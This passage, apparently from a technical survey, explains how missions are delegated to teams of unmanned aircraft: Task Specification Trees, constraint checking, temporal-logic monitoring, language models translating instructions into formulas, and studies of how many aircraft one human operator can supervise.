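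The software can translate logic into a tree and a tree into logic. An operator can therefore build a tree in a graphical tool and still have an exact definition of what it means. If the information in the specification is correct, the flight should match one of the courses of events that the logic allows.

The software has fast and slow layers, as ordinary automatic flight control does. In the three layers described in *HDRC3* (Doherty, Kvarnström and colleagues, 2013), control laws react within milliseconds, programs that carry out routine sequences work in seconds, and planners may need seconds or even minutes. Task Specification Trees belong to the middle layer and connect the other two.

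### Letting a planner choose the steps

An operator can put a goal node in the tree, such as "these five people have received medicine", and let a planner work out the steps. The Linköping group's planner, TFPOP (Threaded Forward-chaining Partial Order Planner), starts from a description of the current situation, the available actions and the goal, and adds one action at a time until the plan reaches the goal.

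A thread is the list of actions for one aircraft. Since an aircraft can't be in two places at once, TFPOP puts the actions within a thread in a fixed order. It orders actions in different threads only when there is a reason to. When it adds an action, it gives priority to the aircraft with the earliest estimated finish time for its current list, which spreads the work.

In an example from the paper, small aircraft load crates of food and medicine onto a carrier, and a larger helicopter flies the carrier to the people who need them. A plan with clock times might tell the helicopter to leave at 10:05, which fails if loading takes until 10:07. TFPOP records only that the helicopter must wait until loading is finished. It estimates how long each action will take, but never uses those estimates to conclude that one action will end before another.

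Before adding an action, the planner checks its precondition, which can be true, false or unknown. If it is false, the planner drops the action immediately. Otherwise it looks for an earlier action that makes the precondition true and records a link between the two. The helicopter's delivery depends on the carrier being loaded, so the link prevents the planner from later adding an action that unloads the carrier too early.

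TFPOP also relies on engineers to write extra preconditions that rule out pointless actions. For example, flying the carrier to a village where nobody needs crates is otherwise allowed, and a planner could waste a lot of time exploring plans that do it. With good preconditions, TFPOP is nearly as fast as planners that produce much more rigid plans.

TFPOP needs a complete description of the situation at the start, which is hard to get after a disaster. In the crate example, aircraft have already searched the area and an operator has approved the delivery points before the planner begins.

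### Finding aircraft that can do the work

Once there is a tree, the delegator needs an agent to accept it. It first broadcasts a query to find agents that can handle the top node. These agents then bid in an auction, where a bid might reflect the extra time an agent would need for the task. The delegator sends a call for proposals to the best bidder, and moves on to the next if the first refuses.

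The candidate does several things before it answers:

1. It checks that it has the fixed abilities that the node needs, such as a camera.
2. It adds its own constraints to those of the mission and has a solver check that they are still consistent.
3. If the node is a goal, it calls a planner and adds the resulting steps to the tree.
4. It finds a contractor for each node directly below, which may be itself, and that contractor goes through the same procedure.

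The constraints come from two sources. The operator might forbid flight above 30 metres or close an area for part of the afternoon. The aircraft adds what it knows about itself, such as its minimum and maximum speed. For a flight, it can also add a formula for the arrival time:

$$t_{\text{end}} = t_{\text{start}} + \frac{\text{distance}}{\text{speed}}$$

The solver looks for values of the variables that satisfy all the constraints at once. In the reactor mission, the constraint $s \ge 90$ is added when the fourth aircraft joins, because only that aircraft can calculate how long its flight will take. The operator therefore doesn't need to know the performance of every aircraft. The variables are spread over several aircraft, so the solvers have to exchange messages to find a common solution.

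An early assignment can make it impossible to finish the rest of the mission on time, for example if a slow aircraft has been given a long flight. The procedure then withdraws some of the earlier assignments and tries others.

In the paper's worked example, four aircraft are available, two of which belong to another operator. The mission is to load four boxes onto a carrier, fly it to a group of survivors and deliver the boxes, and to deliver another box to a survivor far away. The first solution uses only the operator's own two aircraft and takes 58 minutes. The operator then adds a 30-minute limit.

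The software now works out a plan, so the operator doesn't have to do it by hand. The second aircraft can't help with the loading and still reach the distant survivor in time, so the software gives all the loading to the first aircraft. That leaves the first aircraft too little time to deliver every box from the carrier. The software therefore borrows an idle aircraft from the other operator, at a higher cost, to deliver three of the boxes.

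The search tries every possibility before it gives up, which could take a long time. If any of the four aircraft could do any of this mission's ten basic tasks, there would be about a million ways to assign them. The auctions help by putting promising candidates first, and the software can skip back over several assignments when it detects that changing them wouldn't help. Doherty and colleagues also let the planner offer each new action to an aircraft as soon as it adds that action to the plan, so that any refusal comes before the planner has built the rest of the plan around it.

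While the search continues, each aircraft reserves the time and resources for the tasks it has provisionally accepted, so that it does not commit them to another job. The commitments become final only when the operator accepts the complete proposal. The operator can also ask for a different proposal.

### What a successful check proves

When the solver finds an answer, it has shown that the mission's constraints are consistent with each other and with the aircraft's models of themselves. This check catches impossible deadlines, missing cameras and double bookings before takeoff. Doherty and colleagues add the condition that nothing happens that the mission specification and the aircraft models leave out.

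The check doesn't show that the models are true, so a wrong wind estimate can still make its result wrong, as in the valley search. Engineers also have to show by other means that each executor does what the definition of its action requires. If "fly-to" sometimes stops short of its destination, a mission can fail even when its logic is correct.

A check can also wrongly pass a mission when a flight time is uncertain. Suppose the longest flight to the reactor could take from 90 to 130 seconds, depending on the wind. A solver looks for one set of values that works, so if it can set the flight time, it can choose 90 seconds and report success, even though the wind may make the flight take longer. A safe check has to use 130 seconds or show that the mission works for every time in the range. The arrival formula above gives an expected time, so a careful engineer would add a margin.

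Passing the check also doesn't mean that the operator asked for the right thing. In the Fukushima search, each aircraft scans the cells on its own list. If somebody forgets to put a cell on any list, the mission still meets its specification, but no aircraft scans that cell and an injured person there would be missed. The operator reviews the proposal to catch such mistakes, but can easily overlook one missing cell among several hundred. Adding a constraint that every cell must be on some list would catch the mistake reliably.

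### Monitoring the flight

Models can be wrong, so the aircraft has to compare the plan with what happens. *A temporal logic-based planning and execution monitoring framework for unmanned aircraft systems* (Doherty, Kvarnström and Heintz, 2009) describes an execution monitor, a program that tests conditions during the flight and reports when one fails. The conditions are written in the same logic as the plans.

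Engineers choose which conditions are worth monitoring, because most differences between sensor readings and the values the plan predicts don't matter. If the plan predicts an altitude of 5 metres and the sensor gives 4.984, the aircraft shouldn't abort the mission. The software can generate some of the conditions from the plan. If a helicopter picks up a box in one step and puts it down in a later one, the box has to stay attached in between, and the monitor can test for that throughout the flight.

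One condition applies when the helicopter picks up a box with an electromagnet:

$$\Diamond_{[0,5000]}\ \Box_{[0,1000]}\ \text{attached}(\text{helicopter}, \text{box})$$

The diamond means "at some time in this interval" and the square means "throughout this interval", with times in milliseconds. Within five seconds, a period must begin in which the box stays attached for at least one second. The one-second minimum is needed because a magnet might grip the box for a moment and then lose it.

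Sensors are noisy, and one bad reading shouldn't stop a mission. Instead of requiring the measured speed never to exceed a limit $L$, an engineer can require it never to stay above $L$ for more than a second:

$$\Box\ \Diamond_{[0,1000]}\ \text{speed} \le L$$

The monitor tests this by progression, which means updating the formula after each reading, so it doesn't need to store the whole flight. Suppose a reading arrives every 100 milliseconds. After the first reading above the limit, the updated formula requires the speed to drop within 900 milliseconds, and after the second, within 800. A single reading at or below the limit restores the original formula, but the eleventh reading in a row above the limit makes the formula false, and the monitor raises an alarm.

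With this tolerance, the aircraft can fly too fast for a full second before the monitor reacts, and a speed that keeps swinging above and below the limit may never set off the alarm. A stricter formula can require the speed to stay below the limit for some time after it drops. Engineers have to balance missed failures against false alarms, which can also be serious because an aircraft that keeps detecting nonexistent failures may never finish a mission.

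The monitor needs little computing power. On the helicopter's 1.4 GHz computer, it could update about 2,500 formulas like the one for speed every 100 milliseconds, even in the worst case, and the missions the group tried needed a few dozen at most. Getting reliable sensor data takes more effort.

Aircraft that use neural networks to interpret camera images are also harder to monitor, because engineers can't easily verify what happens inside the networks. Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, including researchers at the German Aerospace Center, argue that such aircraft need monitors that check the networks' inputs and outputs during flight.

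### Recovering when something goes wrong

In the 2009 system, a helicopter that detects a failure cancels its plan, brakes if necessary and hovers. An aeroplane would have to circle instead. The helicopter may then run a recovery action for that failure. For example, if it couldn't take off with a loaded carrier, it can lower its estimate of how much it can lift. The helicopter then gathers information about the new situation and makes a new plan.

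Doherty and colleagues made a new plan each time, rather than repairing the old one, because they could use the same planner and because repairs get complicated when several aircraft are involved. If one aircraft fails to deliver medicine, another may have to change its route. The helicopter can stay in the air without the planner because its flight-control computer doesn't need the other two computers on board to keep it flying.

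The 2013 system by Doherty and colleagues allows smaller repairs. A contractor can change details such as its speed during the flight. It can also replace part of the tree or make a new plan for one goal, if the delegator has given it enough freedom.

Suppose a headwind delays the last aircraft in the reactor mission by 20 seconds. All four aircraft can start monitoring at 110 seconds instead of 90 and finish at 290, so they don't need to contact the operator. They do need working radio links to share the new start time. If the delay is 40 seconds, the last aircraft has to speed up. If it can't, it must request a later deadline or a shorter monitoring period from the operator.

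### What the group flew and what it simulated

The group tested some of this on two real Yamaha RMAX helicopters at a training centre for emergency services in southern Sweden. They gave one helicopter an area of 290 by 185 metres to search, and it delegated part of the area to the other. The two took off together, scanned their parts and landed together after 10 minutes, having flown about a kilometre each. The software found all of the people and warm dummies lying in the area, a total of eleven, but also marked three things that weren't bodies.

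That flight is good evidence that one aircraft can divide a simple search with another, but weak evidence about failures. By 2009 the only monitors the group had tested on real helicopters were those for flying, and the helicopters were reliable enough that these monitors had little to detect.

The deliveries of food and medicine were simulated because the winch and electromagnet weren't ready. The simulation used the same flight-control software as the real helicopter. Researchers deliberately caused faults such as dropped boxes, and the simulated physics produced others they hadn't planned, including boxes that bounced and rolled away. Recovery was easier than it would be in reality, because the simulator could supply a dropped box's exact position, whereas a real helicopter would have to search for it.

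Doherty and Heintz reported in *Delegation‐Based Collaboration* that the group had tested the complete system in simulation and some parts of it in real flights. By 2013 a prototype was operational on several of the laboratory's aircraft. The Fukushima mission is a worked example, and the paper doesn't report flying it. This work shows that the method can run on real aircraft, but it doesn't include enough flights to estimate how often a delegated mission would fail.

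### Later work and other mission languages

Task Specification Trees are still in use at WARA-PS, a Swedish research arena where universities and companies test aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles for public safety. The newer trees have nodes for asking a person a question or waiting for their approval. Other nodes monitor a condition and can start another task if the condition fails, so an operator can see the monitoring in the same tree as the rest of the mission. The programme for WASP's *WARA-PS Demonstration Week 2025* (2025) included different kinds of autonomous vehicles working together on such missions.

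Most robots use simpler languages. Behaviour trees and state machines are the most popular foundations for robot mission languages, according to Dragule, Bainomugisha and colleagues (2025) in *Effects of specifying robotic missions in behavior trees and state machines*. A state machine lists the modes a robot can be in, such as "searching" and "returning", and the events that move it from one to another. A behaviour tree arranges tasks in branches and repeatedly checks whether each one has succeeded, failed or is still running. If "land at base" fails, the next branch to try might be "land in the nearest field".

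Both describe well how a robot should react. Neither, in its basic form, contains deadlines or a model of how long a flight takes, so neither can be used on its own to check before takeoff whether 130 + 180 is more than 300. Engineers can add a separate check for that, but a Task Specification Tree already includes the times and constraints in the mission.

*Hierarchical Plan Execution for Cooperative UxV Missions* uses templates, much as Playbook does, to break down missions for teams of military vehicles. A person has to approve the plan, and approval means little unless that person understands what the plan will lead to, so the plan has to be readable at a high level. According to the paper, working out a long mission in full before it starts also takes too much computation unless the planner has information about the context to guide its choices. A plan that leaves the details until later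 is easier to produce and read, but the person has to approve it before some decisions have been made.

Heintz, who helped design the Linköping system, now leads ELLIIT's project *An Agentic Approach to Mixed Initiative Multi-Robot Interaction for Public Safety Applications*. It aims to help one operator manage several robots with vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn images and instructions into actions. These models could spare operators from learning a formal language. But when a model turns a sentence directly into an action, no solver checks the instruction, so a team that wants the checks described here would still need to translate the sentence into a specification first.

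## Can the mission be given in ordinary language?

An operator who can't write a mission specification can still describe a mission in a sentence. A large language model, which is a neural network that has learned from a vast amount of text to continue or answer writing, can turn that sentence into a program of flight commands, a logical formula, or a short form with fields such as "destination".

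The most direct method is to have a model write the aircraft's commands. Given a list of what the aircraft can do, a model can turn "survey the perimeter at 20 m" into waypoints without special training, as *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) explains. Models are slow to write unrestricted programs, so a system called TypeFly limits them to a small language with commands such as take off, move and rotate, which lets them produce a program in under half a second. The simulated system in *PEACE* (2026) adds a separate service that checks every motion command against safety constraints.

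Such a service can keep an aircraft out of a no-fly zone, but it can't check whether the commands carry out the mission the operator wanted. The software needs a mission specification to do that.

### From a sentence to a formula

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a temporal logic, like Temporal Action Logic. Its statements are conditions on measured quantities, such as position and speed. $F$ and $G$ replace the diamond and square of the earlier monitoring formulas. $F_{[0,60]}$ means "at some time in the first 60 seconds" and $G_{[0,60]}$ means "throughout the first 60 seconds".

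Suppose an operator says, "Search area A within 60 seconds and never enter no-fly zone N." A simple translation is:

$$\varphi_1 = F_{[0,60]}\,A \ \wedge\ G_{[0,60]}\,\neg N$$

Here $A$ is true when the aircraft is inside the area, $N$ is true when it is inside the zone, $\wedge$ means "and", and $\neg$ means "not". Both $A$ and $N$ stand for comparisons of numbers. If the area is a square 40 metres wide, $A$ might mean that $x$ is between 60 and 100 metres and $y$ is between 0 and 40.

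STL also measures the margin by which a flight meets a condition. If the aircraft comes no closer than 4 metres to the zone, it meets the second half of the formula with a margin of 4 metres. A planner can therefore look for the path with the largest margin.

The formula $\varphi_1$ is well formed and an aircraft can fly it, but it no longer requires the aircraft to search the whole area. The area can be divided into 16 cells, each 10 metres wide and small enough for one picture. An aircraft that reaches the centre of the nearest cell after 15 seconds has met the first condition and can turn round with 15 cells unseen. Flying over the other centres would take 15 steps of 10 metres, or 30 seconds at 5 metres per second. A full search would therefore take 45 seconds, which the aircraft has time for.

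The word "never" has gone too. After 60 seconds, $\varphi_1$ allows the aircraft to fly home through the no-fly zone. A better translation is:

$$\varphi_2 = F_{[0,60]}\,c_1 \wedge \dots \wedge F_{[0,60]}\,c_{16} \ \wedge\ G_{[0,T]}\,\neg N$$

Here $c_1$ is true when the aircraft is over the centre of the first cell, and so on for the other cells, and $T$ is the latest time the flight can end.

### A translator with a planner behind it

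A real aircraft has flown a mission specified by a formula with both of these gaps. In *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation*, Ping, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked for a search of three rescue areas within 60 seconds that avoided all no-fly zones. Their formula required the aircraft to be inside each area at some moment during the 60 seconds and to stay outside five no-fly zones for that whole time. A DJI Matrice 300, a four-rotor aircraft, completed the route in time and detected a person waiting for rescue, but an aircraft that only clipped the edge of each area would also have satisfied the formula.

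The translator is a small version of the Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters. Ping and colleagues trained it on 20,000 sentences from an existing dataset, each paired with a formula and with step-by-step reasoning added by a larger model. They then used reinforcement learning to reward valid syntax and formulas that resembled the correct one.

On 4,000 other pairs from the same dataset, the translator's formula matched the reference exactly 98.0% of the time. The same model scored 93.3% when trained without the reasoning and 45.2% with no special training. Two older models trained on the same data, one of them 26 times larger, scored 94.8% and 93.1%. A small model can therefore learn the task, but an operator's sentences may be quite different from those in the dataset.

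Ping and colleagues don't break down the remaining 2% by type of error, but one of their simulated missions contains a mistake. The instruction is to visit one of two intermediate targets on the way to a goal. The formula requires the aircraft to visit one of these targets and the goal but doesn't specify the order, so the aircraft could go to the goal first.

Once it has a formula, the system plans the flight by solving a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. In the simulations, the planner divides the flight into one-second steps and gives each part of the formula a yes-or-no variable at each step. $F_{[0,60]}$ requires a "yes" in at least one of the 61 steps from 0 to 60, and $G_{[0,60]}$ requires a "yes" in all of them. The program also limits the aircraft's speed to 5 metres per second and caps its acceleration. The aircraft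 can move 5 metres between steps, so an engineer should add a buffer around each no-fly zone to stop the path from cutting a corner.

If no path exists, the solver finds a small set of conflicting constraints. In one simulation, the aircraft had to reach a goal within 20 seconds, but an obstacle made that impossible. A language model received the instruction, the formula and the conflict, and chose to relax the deadline rather than the location. The solver then extended the deadline to 30 seconds. The system never lets the model relax obstacles or no-fly zones.

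This repair step deals with impossible missions, whether or not a bad translation caused them. It doesn't help with $\varphi_1$, because the planner finds a path and the repair is never triggered. The repair can also change something the operator cares about. If the 20-second deadline mattered, arriving after 30 seconds could make the flight useless. A contractor in the sense used earlier would ask the operator before changing the deadline, but this system changes it automatically.

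### A model that only fills in a form

Yuan, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Generation LLM for UAV*, gave the language model a smaller job. In their system, NeLV, a pilot might ask for a check of all forests within 5 kilometres of Purdue University. The model fills in four fields: starting point (Purdue University), target (forests), range (5,000 metres) and number of aircraft (one by default). If the pilot then mentions having five aircraft, the model changes only the number of aircraft.

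Conventional programs handle the remaining steps. A route planner chooses which places to visit and in what order, and a path planner adds waypoints that avoid restricted airspace and bad weather. A control platform adds the standard patterns for takeoff and landing, and a monitoring system lets a safety pilot watch the flight and intervene. The pilot approves the interpretation, the route and the path in turn before uploading the mission.

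In its best-known result, NeLV succeeded on 97.4% of medium-range missions and 97.7% of long-range ones. Yuan and colleagues ran the system on 1,000 random pairs of airports in Indiana and 1,000 across the continental United States. A mission counted as a success if the planners produced a trajectory that met their constraints, so these rates don't measure how well the model understands instructions. In Indiana, all 26 failures were paths that entered restricted airspace. Of the 23 long-range failures, 17 entered restricted airspace, seven had turns that were too sharp and one ran out of fuel, with two missions having two of these problems. The planner flags these violations, so the pilot can correct them before takeoff.

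Yuan and colleagues report planned trajectories but no results from flying them. They planned for the Windracers ULTRA, a cargo aircraft with a maximum takeoff weight of 510 kilograms. Their example trip from New York to Los Angeles assumes the aircraft cruises at about 30,000 feet (9,100 metres), although they list its maximum altitude as 4,000 metres.

They tested the language model separately, trying eight models on 300 conversations from a public collection of everyday task requests. The models filled in between 69.7% and 86.5% of the fields correctly, compared with 41.1% for the best method without a neural network. Even at 86.5%, a mission with four fields would be entirely correct only 56% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. The pilot's approval is therefore essential, but four fields are easy to read.

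The form loses anything it has no field for. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a pilot who says a delivery contains urgent medicine. The model can't pass that on, so the route planner treats the flight like any other. STL can express more, including deadlines and the order of events, but a formula is harder for an operator to check than a form.

### How well newer models translate

Scores depend heavily on the test. In *ReasonSTL*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) built a harder test in which 73% of the examples need a calculation, such as converting 10,000 feet to 3,048 metres or half an hour to 1,800 seconds. They also trained their own model, which has four billion parameters and can call a program to do the arithmetic.

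| Model | Exact match, English | Right meaning, judged by people | Exact match, handwritten test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonSTL | 51% | 53% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 53% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 31% | 50% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22% | not reported | not reported |

Exact matching undercounts the general-purpose models' correct formulas, because a formula can differ from the reference and still mean the same thing. Even so, the human judges found about half of the formulas wrong. The general-purpose models often chose the wrong operator, made mistakes with units or confused one measured quantity with another.

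Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, looked more closely at the errors. They gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each, which produced 450 formulas. The best model, GPT 5.2, was right 83% of the time on a single attempt. The most common error, with 32 cases, was leaving out part of the requirement. Only two formulas had incorrect syntax.

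One requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions. A model's formula permitted the override when neither condition held, but didn't forbid it when either did. A system that always allowed the override would have satisfied it. The formula looks reasonable, and someone unused to formal logic could easily approve it.

Sometimes the sentence itself has more than one meaning. Suppose an operator says, "Reach the bridge within 60 seconds and avoid the road for 30 seconds." The 30 seconds could start at takeoff or on arrival at the bridge:

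$$F_{[0,60]}\,\text{bridge} \wedge G_{[0,30]}\,\neg\text{road} \qquad\text{or}\qquad F_{[0,60]}\big(\text{bridge} \wedge G_{[0,30]}\,\neg\text{road}\big)$$

*Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT had to write a formula for each possible reading of five ambiguous sentences. Eleven of its 14 formulas matched a valid reading, and the main error was attaching the "avoid" condition to the wrong time.

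Today's strongest models are newer than those in these tests and would probably make fewer mistakes. But if a sentence and its context fit two readings, even a better model can't reliably pick the one the operator meant.

### Which checks catch which errors

Syntax errors are the easiest to catch. A program checks the formula against the rules of the language and sends any error back to the model. In *As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026), the models often mismatched parentheses in long formulas but corrected every syntax error within the ten-retry limit.

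A solver catches impossible missions if its models are accurate. Neither check catches a formula with the wrong meaning, so $\varphi_1$ passes both. Nothing in the formula shows that the operator wanted all 16 cells photographed. To find the error, a person has to compare the formula with what the operator meant, or software has to compare it with a separate account of the operator's intent.

Zuzuárregui and Carpin tried to produce that separate account automatically, for a farm robot in simulation. One copy of Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the robot's plan from an instruction, and another wrote a formula from the same instruction without seeing the plan. Software generated examples of behaviour the formula would allow, and GPT-5, a model from a different company, judged whether they fitted the instruction. A model checker, a program that explores every possible course of a plan, then tested the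 plan against the formula.

The system succeeded in 63 of 70 trials, and 11 of its 14 missions succeeded every time. It also caught a misreading of a request for "2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other", which could mean two readings in total or two for each tree. But the accounts aren't fully independent, because the same model wrote the plan and the formula, and all three models worked from the same sentence. If the operator leaves something out, all three can miss it.

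One farmer asked the robot to plant a 300-foot row in a field of about 285 by 275 feet. The models had the field's dimensions, but the system didn't reject the request as out of bounds, and a 300-foot planting mission is among the missions with perfect scores. Zuzuárregui and Carpin conclude that such systems also need rules that apply to every mission. NeLV already does this for airspace by taking restricted areas from published data, so the pilot doesn't have to mention them and the language model can't leave them out.

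Another approach is to estimate how likely a translation is to be wrong and withhold the doubtful ones. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses two checks. It has a model translate the formula back into English and compare the result with the original instruction, and it repeats the translation several times to see whether the formulas agree. Each check is weak on its own, but combining them helps. When GPT-5.2 has produced one right and one wrong STL formula, either check alone rates the wrong one as more suspicious only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

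Wang and colleagues set a cut-off using examples with known answers. With 199 examples and a 5% limit on errors, the software may accept at most nine wrong formulas from those examples, because $(9+1)/(199+1) = 5\%$. The limit holds on average, and only if new instructions resemble the examples. The 5% is a share of all instructions, including those the software withholds. If the software accepts a fifth of all instructions, a quarter of the accepted formulas could therefore be wrong without exceeding the limit.

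The operator still knows best what they meant. De Cubber and Doroftei (2026), in *Human-Friendly Control of Drones and Drone Swarms Using Natural Language*, propose a system that accepts only a fixed set of task types and can show its interpretation before the aircraft flies, but they haven't reported an experiment with it. Example flights may be easier to judge than formulas, and Zuzuárregui and Carpin's system can show its examples to a person instead of a model. An operator who would miss a faulty symbol in $\varphi_1$ would probably notice an example flight that reaches only one corner of the area before returning.

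### How developers use these models

*When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects* (Chen, Que and colleagues, 2025) analysed 74 papers and 56 GitHub projects, and surveyed 52 developers of unmanned aircraft. Of these developers, 21 had started a project with a language model, and four of those had deployed one. The other 31 developers' most common reasons for not starting were that existing technology already met their needs (55%), that the models didn't perform well enough (52%) and that the models posed security risks (45%).

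In 71% of the GitHub projects, the model generated control logic or commands, and in 52% it interpreted an operator's instructions. But only 11% built the model into the flight control system and gave it direct responsibility for control. Of the developers surveyed, 83% preferred to have the model help with planning and leave control to conventional software. They rated the maturity of interpreting instructions at 2.89 and of generating commands at 2.51, on a scale where 5 means very mature.

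The survey is small and drew mainly on people who share code publicly, so it may not represent companies that build commercial aircraft. Language models have also improved since the survey. The developers' preference still fits the evidence from NeLV and from Ping and colleagues. Both designs use a language model to interpret the request and conventional software to plan and fly the route.

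## What must the person in charge still do, and can they do it?

Someone who delegates a mission leaves the steering to the aircraft but still has to choose the goal, approve the plan, watch the flight and step in when the aircraft meets something it can't handle. Experiments suggest that people can choose and approve plans quickly with a good delegation interface (the screens and controls used to hand over tasks). There is much less evidence that they can watch several aircraft and step in on time, although a proposed US rule for unmanned aircraft relies on them to do both.

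### Plays and manual control in RoboFlag

Some early tests of Playbook, the play-calling software, used a simulated game called RoboFlag, in which two teams of robots each try to capture the other's flag. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) describes three experiments in which one person supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. Depending on the test, participants could call plays, set waypoints by hand, or do both.

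In the first experiment, plays helped people complete more missions, and do so faster, when they couldn't predict whether the opponents would attack or defend. In the second, people did best when they could mix plays with manual control, although they reported a slightly higher workload. The third compared eight interfaces, which differed in how much detail a command needed and whether it could go to several robots at once. People did better with the flexible interfaces when they controlled four robots, but not when they controlled eight. This is probably because choosing how to control a robot takes time, and someone with eight robots has less time for each.

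Plays can also reduce performance when none fits the situation. Suppose the only attacking play sends every robot forward together, and the opponents leave one side of the field open. A person with manual control can send one robot round that side, but a person who has only plays must use an unsuitable one or wait. Later RoboFlag research found that people with few robots had more trouble when they could use only automated behaviours.

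These experiments are a good test of how fast people can give instructions, but a weaker guide to how carefully they would supervise real aircraft, because nobody is harmed when a robot is lost in a game.

### The US Army and NASA trials

The US Army and NASA used the same idea, which they called delegation control, for military aircraft. Slides from NASA describe a simulation in which the operator had to mark a target with a laser from one aircraft and fire at it from another. With separate tools, this took six steps: arm the laser, mark the target, send its coordinates to the second aircraft, switch to that aircraft, arm the missile and fire. A script that combined the laser steps cut the total to four. With a play, the operator selected "Prosecute Target" and then fired.

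With plays, participants reacted fastest, scored highest on a second task they did at the same time, and rated their workload lowest. The slides don't give the number of participants, so it is hard to know how reliable these differences are. The play also removes steps in which a person might notice a mistake, such as sending the coordinates by hand, so the operator needs a display that shows the target clearly before they fire.

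The team then ran two demonstrations in California. At Fort Ord on 23 April 2009, it used delegation control to direct a Yamaha RMAX helicopter, a ground rover and two simulated aircraft. The helicopter and the rover worked together to deliver a load hanging under the helicopter. At Fort Hunter Liggett on 19 May 2011, the team directed an RMAX, a small fixed-wing aircraft called a ScanEagle, and two simulated aircraft.

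The 2011 plays covered scouting a route, supporting a convoy and helping troops under fire. In NASA's example for troops under fire, a single call sends one aircraft to watch from above and look for escape routes, a second to show what is happening on the ground, and a third to drop medical supplies. The demonstrations show that the interface works with real vehicles. The 2011 flights were partly meant to measure operators' performance and workload, but the slides include no results for either.

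### The IMPACT interface

The US Air Force Research Laboratory built a control station called IMPACT that lets one person defend a military base using air, ground and sea vehicles. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022) gives the example of an operator calling a play to watch a building. The software recommends a vehicle based on travel time and fuel, plans a route around no-fly zones, and alerts the operator if the vehicle will be late.

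IMPACT's first evaluation had only seven participants. In a later evaluation, 24 people tried its task list, half with a human teammate and half with a software teammate. Their average ratings for the list's appearance, icons, priorities and clarity about what to do next were between 4.0 and 4.5 out of 5.

But they also wanted to see whether a task was complete without opening another window, and to see which plays belonged to which task. Both requests matter for safety, because a busy operator can easily miss an unfinished task if the display doesn't show it. Frost and colleagues put a progress bar under each task and gave each task and its plays the same colour, but hadn't yet tested whether the new design improved performance.

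### German pilots and a planning program

Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte (2021) took more detailed measurements in a fighter simulator near Munich. In *Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation*, eight experienced German Air Force pilots commanded unmanned combat aircraft from the cockpit. They scheduled tasks by hand in two missions and used a planning program in two others. With the program, a pilot could specify a task's exact start time, its place in one aircraft's task list, or only which aircraft would do it, or could leave all of this to the program.

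Delegating a task took 0.9 seconds less on average with the program. The analysis left out delegations that took more than 20 seconds, most of which came from manual planning, so the real average time saved was probably larger. But the statistical test covered more than 400 delegations by only eight pilots. Delegations by the same pilot tend to be alike, so the result is less certain than the test suggests.

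The program helped more when a new task affected other tasks. For example, if an extra scouting task delays an attack, the program also reschedules everything that depends on the attack, which the pilot would otherwise have to do by hand. Giving one task to a whole team was 9.5 seconds faster on average than giving each aircraft its part, and the pilots chose the team option in 81% of the situations that called for teamwork.

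The pilots made three planning errors by hand and two with the program. On average, they took about three minutes to find and fix an error made by hand and 20 seconds to fix one made with the program, because the program displayed a warning about the conflict. Heilemann and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that people would correct errors faster when planning by hand. Five errors are too few to settle the question, although it makes sense that a warning would help.

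The program distributed 105 tasks from these team commands, and three of the pilots moved nine of them to another aircraft. Heilemann and colleagues take this as a sign that pilots can spot and correct the program's bad decisions. However, the program had given all nine tasks to the pilot's own aircraft, and the pilot didn't want to do them. A pilot who notices unwanted work might still miss a task given to the wrong unmanned aircraft.

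### How many aircraft can one person supervise?

The number of aircraft that one person can supervise is called the fan-out. A simple formula for it uses the neglect time $NT$, which is how long an aircraft can safely fly without attention, and the interaction time $IT$, which is how long each intervention takes:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

If an aircraft can fly alone for 240 seconds and each intervention takes 30 seconds, the operator has time to help eight others while the first flies alone. The fan-out, or the number of aircraft one operator can manage, is therefore 240/30 + 1 = 9.

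This assumes that the operator can start giving useful commands at once. If each intervention also involves 30 seconds of waiting, for example while the operator works out what the aircraft is doing, it takes 60 seconds in total and the fan-out falls to 240/60 + 1 = 5.

Even these figures are upper limits, because they leave the operator no time to rest. With nine aircraft and no waiting, each aircraft needs attention every 240 + 30 = 270 seconds, and the nine interventions take 9 × 30 = 270 seconds. If the operator should be busy at most 70% of the time, the limit is six aircraft.

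The formula also assumes that requests for help are evenly spread, but a thunderstorm could affect all nine aircraft at once. At 30 seconds per aircraft, the last would wait 8 × 30 = 240 seconds. If each can circle safely for only two minutes, the operator can reach five of them in time. An engineer should also calculate how many aircraft one person can help in the worst likely emergency.

According to NASA's slides, the ratio of people to aircraft depends on the neglect time, the length of each intervention and how the interventions are distributed. Better automation can increase the neglect time, plays can shorten the interventions, and a display that predicts workload can help the operator prepare for busy periods. One drone delivery project in the slides initially aimed for one person to supervise four aircraft, with a long-term goal of four people for 400.

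If each intervention takes 30 seconds, an operator supervising 100 aircraft would need to be able to leave each one alone for 99 × 30 = 2,970 seconds, or about 50 minutes (its "neglect time"). Many small electric aircraft can't fly that long, so most flights would have to need no help. The operator's main job would then be to respond to rare failures.

### Overtrust and late takeover

Better automation lets one person supervise more aircraft but gives them less reason to pay attention to each. *Delegation Interfaces for Human Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Parasuraman and Miller, 2006) lists poorer awareness of the situation as one of automation's drawbacks, along with accidents when automation is combined with badly designed interfaces and unlucky events. Automation can also increase workload and the need for training.

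Suppose a planning program makes one dangerous mistake in every 1,000 flights, and an operator approves 20 flights a day. The operator would receive a dangerous plan about once every 50 working days. On the other days, someone who approves plans without reading them gets the same results as someone who checks carefully, and finishes sooner. Even an operator who starts out careful can therefore come to trust the program too much.

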